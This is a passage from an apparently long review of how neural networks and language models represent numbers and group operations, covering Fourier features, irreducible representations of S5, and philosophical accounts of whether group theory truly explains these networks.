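The two vocabularies overlap almost completely for the last digit. Any function of a number's last digit is a constant plus waves with periods of 10, 5, 10/3, 2.5 and 2. Numbers with the same last digit also form a coset of the multiples of 10, so the ambiguity between irreps and cosets that arose for S5 arises here too. For example, one of Feucht and colleagues' neurons has two factors, one that responds when the hour in the question is a multiple of 5 and one that responds when the number of hours to add leaves remainder 1 after division by 5. This neuron could be an entry in a lookup table for addition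 modulo 5 or a component of a wave with period 5.

The tens digit would allow a sharper test, because a neuron that depends only on the tens digit responds equally to 40 and 49, but one that follows a single smooth wave of period 100 does not.

### Why the same periods recur

*Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) compared the number embeddings of eight models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families. The 63 strongest frequencies were the same in all eight.

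This agreement does not necessarily mean that the models have learned arithmetic. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every system it examined, including word embeddings that predate modern language models. A count of how often each number occurs in the training text has the same peaks, presumably because people write round numbers more often.

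Fu and colleagues then tested whether a linear classifier could predict a number's last digit from its embedding. In the table, a score of 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. All the systems have the peaks, and the trained ones each have about 300 million weights.

| System | Score for the last digit |
|---|---|
| Transformer | 85 |
| Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent network | 78 |
| Transformer, with numbers exchanged between passages | 29 |
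| Transformer, with each number replaced by a random draw | about 0 |
| LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network | about 0 |
| Counts of each number in the text | about 0 |

The random draws preserve how common each number is but destroy its connection to the surrounding words. They produce the Fourier peaks, but the last digit can't be read reliably from the embeddings. Fu and colleagues prove that this is possible in general. A peak shows that the average embedding differs between last digits, but the embeddings of individual numbers can vary so much that those with different last digits overlap. They therefore criticise Nanda and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues for inferring modular structure from Fourier peaks. The criticism applies only to the evidence from spectra, since both teams also removed frequencies and measured how much worse the models performed.

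To separate the effect of arithmetic from that of text, Fu and colleagues also trained transformers from random weights on addition alone. When every number was a single token, the peaks varied with the optimiser and random seed and did not consistently fall at periods 2, 5 and 10. The input contained no digits, so base ten could not influence the model. When numbers of up to nine digits were split into three-digit tokens, the peaks appeared at the expected periods with both optimisers, and classifiers could recover remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly. The experiments used only two seeds per optimiser, but the difference between the two setups is large.

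Splitting the numbers matters because it makes each output token a sum modulo 1,000, apart from a possible carry. Group theory then applies directly, but the frequencies are not all interchangeable, unlike those for a prime modulus. Modulo 1,000, no relabelling turns period 2 into another period, and period 10 can be exchanged only with 10/3. Symmetry therefore permits a preference for particular periods but does not predict that preference.

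The periods depended on the base. Models trained on addition in base 15 learned remainders modulo 3, 5 and 15. In base 16, the peaks fell at arbitrary frequencies and the classifiers stayed at chance. Fu and colleagues attribute this to factorisation. Addition modulo 10 splits into independent additions modulo 2 and 5, and addition modulo 15 into additions modulo 3 and 5, but addition modulo 16 does not split in this way. This may explain why the base 16 models had no preferred periods. However, such a split is not generally necessary for learning waves, because small networks learn clear frequencies for prime moduli, which do not split either.

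Periodic features can arise from how often round numbers appear, from the contexts in which numbers appear, or from modular sums that tokenization creates. Only the modular sums are a group composition task, so finding the same periods in many language models does not by itself support the group-theoretic account of small networks.

### Modular addition inside a larger task

*Assign and Add* (Exoo, Bietti and Sous, 2026) studies a two-layer transformer that is more similar to the small networks. The model is trained on sequences such as "c = 1, b = 17, a = 42, b + 19 = ?", where it has to look up the variable and then add modulo 59. About 30% of the possible pairs of numbers never appeared in training, either directly or through variables, but the model correctly answered 99.4% of a test set built from such pairs.

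In the second layer, attention finds the two numbers, applies the same linear map to both, and passes the sum of the results to a layer of neurons. Exoo and colleagues isolated this last part of the network and ran it on every pair of numbers, and it was 99.94% accurate. The same neurons do the addition whether the problem contains numbers or variables.

Each neuron's pre-activation closely matches a wave in one number plus a wave in the other, as in networks trained on modular addition alone. Because both numbers pass through the same map, the two waves should have nearly equal phases, which is the first step of the Pizza algorithm. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) reports a related result for small models trained on modular addition and subtraction in several artificial languages. Five Fourier components of the neurons' activity were necessary and sufficient to preserve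 the models' performance.

The known circuit can therefore remain as one part of a larger computation. But the task is still addition modulo a prime, with a separate token for each number, so decimal notation cannot make any period more likely than another. The symmetry argument predicts that the frequencies will vary between runs. Exoo and colleagues' detailed analysis covers a single run, so it cannot test this prediction.

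## Whether the group theory explains the networks or redescribes them

Most accounts of these networks use the vocabulary of group theory, but this alone does not show that the theory explains the networks. A description of a trained circuit and its training history might already account for everything the network does. Philosophers have proposed several standards for what counts as an explanation, and some have applied them to neural networks. None appears to have applied them to group composition, so what the standards imply for that case has to be inferred from the philosophers' general arguments.

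### Causes, constraints and levels

Most accounts of scientific explanation equate explaining something with describing its causes, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mathematical Explanation*. In James Woodward's interventionist version, one variable causes another if a suitable change to the first would change the second. A suitable change overrides whatever normally sets the first variable and affects the second only through the first. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) connects this view with mechanistic explanation, in which researchers alter parts of a system one at a time to learn what each contributes.

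When Jeong and colleagues rotated embeddings partway through training, generalisation sped up. Their control rotation towards a random subspace makes it unlikely that disturbing the network was enough to cause this. The result therefore supports a causal explanation of part of the delay before generalisation.

In *Machine Learning models as Mathematics*, Buijsman objects that a network is a mathematical object and that only the computer running it contains causes. But Buijsman argues that researchers can still ask what would have happened if a network's inputs, data or internal values had been different, because changes to them meet Woodward's other conditions.

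Lange (2013) argues in *What Makes a Scientific Explanation Distinctively Mathematical?* that some explanations do not work by describing causes. In his example, a mother fails to divide 23 strawberries evenly among three children without cutting any, because 23 is not divisible by three. The number of strawberries is a cause of her failure, since she could have succeeded with 24. But in Lange's view, the number explains her failure by making success mathematically impossible. No method of handing out the strawberries could have worked, even under different laws of nature.

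Explanations also differ in what they are about, and David Marr distinguished three levels in 1982. The *computational level* covers what a system computes and why that is the right thing to compute, the *algorithmic level* covers its representations and steps, and the *implementation level* covers the machinery. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) places a neural network's matrix multiplications and hardware at the implementation level. Researchers already know nearly everything about that level but lack an account at the other two.

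For group composition, the character formula belongs to the computational level. Scoring each candidate c by χ(abc⁻¹) works because a faithful character peaks only at the identity, whatever mechanism produces the scores. Matrix multiplication, coset detection and ρ-set circuits are competing accounts of the algorithm. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) argues similarly that human behaviour can fit a formal system because the system correctly describes the problem, while the underlying mechanism only approximates the system. Logits that correlate with characters are likewise weak evidence that a network computes the logits by multiplying matrices.

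*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that neural networks blur the boundary between algorithm and implementation. In modular addition, for example, the neurons' evenly spread phases could be treated as part of a numerical integration algorithm or as a way of implementing the Pizza algorithm with ReLUs.

### Limits that no training can evade

The accuracy ceiling fits Lange's model closely, because an S5 network with only the trivial and sign irreps cannot get more than one pair in 60 right, whatever its architecture or training.

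In the S5 experiments, the ceiling explains why the networks' accuracy is no higher, but not why they reached it. Training explains that, and their exact score also depended on the rule for breaking ties. Lange makes the same distinction about honeycombs. Bees build hexagonal cells because using less wax gave their ancestors an advantage, which is a causal explanation that includes some mathematics. The narrower fact that no other division of a flat comb into equal areas would need less wax has a purely mathematical explanation.

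The closest published parallel is in *Topological explanations of deep neural networks* (Rabiza, 2026), which analyses an example from Christopher Olah. A network has to separate points near zero from points further out on both sides. If it has smooth, steadily increasing activation functions and only one hidden unit per layer, it can't do this, however many layers it has. Rabiza adds that with two hidden units the network would have classified the points correctly.

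The constraint alone is not enough for that last step, because a second unit makes success possible but training still has to find the right weights. In the S5 experiments, for example, networks restricted to half of the standard irrep's block could have reached 100% but stayed far below it.

### One run and many runs

Frequencies modulo a prime are interchangeable under the usual training conditions, so networks trained from different seeds do not learn any one frequency more often than the others. This symmetry does not explain why a given run learned the frequencies it did.

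The run's starting weights and training sample cause that outcome. Ding and colleagues changed how often one frequency survived by changing its initial strength, which is an intervention in Woodward's sense. The two explanations are compatible because one concerns the probabilities and the other what happened in a particular run.

It is less clear whether the symmetry explanation is mathematical in Lange's sense. Lange discusses a similar case, in which someone throws spinning sticks into the air. At any moment more of them are nearly horizontal than nearly vertical, because there are more ways to be horizontal. But this explains the observation only if the throw and the air favour no direction. If every stick spun about a horizontal axis, vertical sticks would be as common as horizontal ones. Lange counts the explanation as distinctively mathematical only if the absence of a favoured direction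 is not part of the explanation.

For frequencies, the evenness of the starting embeddings seems to be part of the explanation. If a researcher strengthened frequency 1 in every starting embedding, it would presumably survive more often, even though the addition table would not change. The explanation is therefore more like explaining a coin's long-run behaviour by its fairness than like the strawberry example.

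### Why irreps appear at all

A group's multiplication table determines which irreps exist, but not whether a network will learn to use them. The memorising network of Morwani and colleagues doesn't use them, Memana's single neuron can stop training before it settles on a frequency, and unrestricted S5 networks failed to generalise without weight decay. Explaining why irreps appear therefore requires facts about the loss, the architecture and the optimiser.

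Chughtai and colleagues suggested that representations suit neural networks because both work by multiplying and adding matrices. Later evidence from S5 weakens this suggestion, since neurons can use functions from an irreducible representation without the network multiplying that representation's matrices.

*The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) points out that researchers can apply Marr's levels either to a trained network or to the learning process that produced it. Why irreps appear is a question about the learning process. He et al. answer it for networks whose neurons square their inputs, under idealised training.

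Their conclusion follows mathematically from their assumptions, but that is not enough to make it an explanation by constraint. *The Directionality of Distinctively Mathematical Explanations* (Craver and Povich, 2017) shows that causal explanations can easily meet the same standard. The length of a flagpole's shadow has a textbook causal explanation, yet it follows by trigonometry alone once the premises include the pole's height, the sun's angle and the straight path of light.

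A training run is an extreme example, because the final frequencies follow by arithmetic alone from the seed, the data and the exact update rule. The useful difference between the claims is how much each assumes. The accuracy ceiling holds for every architecture and optimiser, whereas the frequencies of one run depend on all its details.

| Claim | What it explains | Kind of explanation | What it assumes |
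|---|---|---|---|
| A faithful character peaks only at the identity | Why the scoring rule picks the right answer | Mathematical, at the computational level | The group and a faithful irrep |
| Accuracy is at most one over the size of the kernel | Why restricted networks never do better | Mathematical constraint | The group and the permitted irreps |
| Frequencies modulo a prime are interchangeable | Why no frequency is favoured across many runs | Symmetry of a random process | Inputs, starting weights, sampling and an optimiser that treat all numbers alike |
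| A frequency's initial strength affects its survival | Why one run keeps some frequencies and loses others | Causal | A particular architecture and training set-up |
| Squaring neurons end with single irreps | Why irreps appear | A learning process analysed mathematically | The activation, the loss and idealised training |
| Weights follow the ρ-set formulas | How a trained network finds ab | Mechanism, at the algorithmic level | The trained weights |
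| Weights concentrate on a few irreps | Nothing by itself | Description | The trained weights |

### Every function has a Fourier expansion

One objection is that finding irreps in the weights is trivial, because any list of weights has a Fourier expansion, including random weights and the weights of a network that has memorised the multiplication table.

Some uses of group theory would only redescribe the network. Lange rejects the explanation that a planet's orbit is elliptical because its distances from two fixed points have a constant sum. The mathematics is correct, but the premise only restates what needed explaining. Saying that a network has five frequencies because its weights are sums of five waves would explain nothing for the same reason.

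Researchers found that the networks' weights are sparse when expanded in the group's irreps. In the main S5 network of Chughtai and colleagues, for example, one irrep accounts for nearly all of the input embeddings. It matters that the multiplication table fixes the irreps before training begins, because one could always construct some set of functions in which given weights look sparse.

The pattern also repeats from layer to layer. In the network of Nanda and colleagues, all five frequencies in the map to the logits are among the six in the embedding. Two sets of these sizes drawn at random from the 56 possible frequencies would overlap this fully about once in 640,000 tries. *Evaluating Explanations* says that an explanation has *co-explanation* when it accounts for several observations better together than one by one. This is measured by dividing the probability the explanation gives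 to all the observations jointly by the product of the probabilities it gives to each, then taking the logarithm. The claim that one circuit runs through all the layers scores well on this measure because, if it is true, a frequency in the embedding is much more likely to appear in the map to the logits too.

In some networks with one hidden layer, individual neurons are sparse but the network as a whole uses nearly all frequencies. Sparsity also does not guarantee that a network uses the features, as Fu and colleagues showed with Fourier peaks that carried no usable information about a number's last digit. Rabiza similarly criticizes studies that link geometric patterns in data to a network's outputs, arguing that a stable correlation explains nothing unless changing the pattern would change the output. Ablations provide evidence of such an effect in the small networks.

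Even so, the sparsity in the weights itself needs explaining. *Mechanistic?* (2024) describes a narrow definition of mechanistic interpretability that excludes descriptions of representational structure because they do not identify causes. The reply to the triviality objection shows that the group theory describes something real about the networks, but an explanation of the sparsity has to come from the theory of training.

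### Running the explanation backwards

Craver and Povich object that arguments of Lange's kind work equally well in reverse. For example, if Mary divided her strawberries evenly among three children, it follows that she did not have 23, because 23 is not divisible by three. But the even division is only evidence about how many strawberries she had and does not explain the number. The mathematical premise is the same in both directions, so something else must determine which direction is explanatory.

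The accuracy ceiling is reversible too:

| | Forwards | Backwards |
|---|---|---|
| Fact about the network | It has only the trivial and sign irreps of S5 | It answers every pair correctly |
| Mathematical premise | Accuracy is at most one over the size of the kernel | The same |
| Conclusion | It answers at most one pair in 60 correctly | Its irreps are jointly faithful |

The backward argument is valid and could help someone inspect an unfamiliar network. It explains nothing in the restricted experiments, because Jeong and colleagues chose the irreps before training began. The objection is therefore partly correct, because the theorem alone does not establish what explains what.

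Buijsman suggests that in software, the direction of explanation may come from the order of steps, since earlier steps determine later ones. Jeong and colleagues' experiment has such an order, because they imposed the restriction before training the network and measuring its accuracy. Buijsman doubts that the order of steps can give a direction to constraints in general. For example, the theorem that no classifier can satisfy three common measures of fairness at once, except in special cases, doesn't describe a sequence of steps. The general inequality between accuracy and kernel size also has no direction, but there is one when it is applied to a particular restricted network.

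In ordinary training, the backward argument can become part of an explanation. If a network used only the sign irrep, most of its answers would be wrong, and gradient descent could reduce the loss by strengthening other irreps. A successful network therefore has a faithful set of irreps partly because an unfaithful set would leave the loss high. Craver and Povich allow a similar exception for intentions, such as when Mary bakes a certain number of cookies because she plans to share them evenly. Gradient descent has no plans, but it adjusts the weights in response to errors. The theorem can thus support explanations in both directions, depending on how the network acquired its irreps.

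Lange replies that the empirical premise must be part of the task or arrangement in question. The restriction to two irreps meets this condition because it defines the experiment. Perfect accuracy does not seem to meet it, unless the question is reworded to include it, as in "Why do perfectly accurate networks have faithful irreps?" *Modality and constitution in distinctively mathematical explanations* argues that Lange's condition is too obscure to block such rewordings without an ad hoc rule or a strong theory of essences.

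Lange (2025), in *Defending “Distinctively Mathematical” Scientific Explanations*, answers critics who say that his account would turn every causal explanation involving mathematical facts into a mathematical one. This dispute matters little for the ceiling, because Craver and Povich also accept that every mechanism must work within the limits of mathematical possibility.

### Whether a circuit and its history are enough

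Another objection is that group theory is unnecessary. For any one network, researchers could record the seed, the data and every update, then describe the resulting circuit neuron by neuron. This would show what caused each weight and each answer, so irreps might seem to add only a shorter notation.

Lange's example of the double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from another, suggests what such a record would miss. A simple double pendulum and one with uneven weights, driven by springs, both have at least four positions in which they can remain at rest. We can find these positions by calculating the forces in each system, but two separate calculations make the agreement look like a coincidence. The space of possible positions is a torus for every double pendulum, and its shape explains why both must have at least four rest positions.

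Similarly, a neuron-by-neuron description of a single S5 network lets one calculate the answers to all 14,400 pairs and find that each is correct. In an exact ρ-set circuit, which some trained networks closely approximate, symmetry explains why success on one pair guarantees success on all of them.

The difference is larger when researchers move to a new group. A description of the circuit for addition modulo 113 gives no reason to expect any particular circuit in a network trained on S5. With group theory, researchers can identify what corresponds to a frequency in S5, namely an irreducible representation (irrep), and Chughtai and colleagues found irreps in the networks for all seven groups they studied. *Evaluating Explanations* argues that circuit research often lacks general laws about which circuits to expect, and compares cataloguing a model's features to naming beetles without learning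 how they evolved.

Such laws may also come from the difficulty of the task. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) develops the idea that harder tasks have fewer solutions, so networks that solve them should resemble one another. It derives a linear map between minimal solutions in ReLU networks. The task of modular addition alone does not force this much agreement. Two of the networks that Nanda and colleagues trained modulo 113 had no frequencies in common. No linear map can turn one network's waves into the other's, so embeddings made only of these waves cannot be linearly related. Either set of frequencies is enough to perform addition, and trained networks need not be minimal.

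The results so far therefore give good reason to look for irreps in the weights of a network trained on an unstudied group, but much less reason to expect a particular circuit. Irreps appeared in networks trained on one new group after another, but the matrix-multiplication account was less secure for S5 than for modular addition. *Evaluating Explanations* opens with that account and the coset account as an example of two apparently valid explanations that cannot both be right. The ρ-set account fails for most of the A5 networks that Wu and colleagues inspected.
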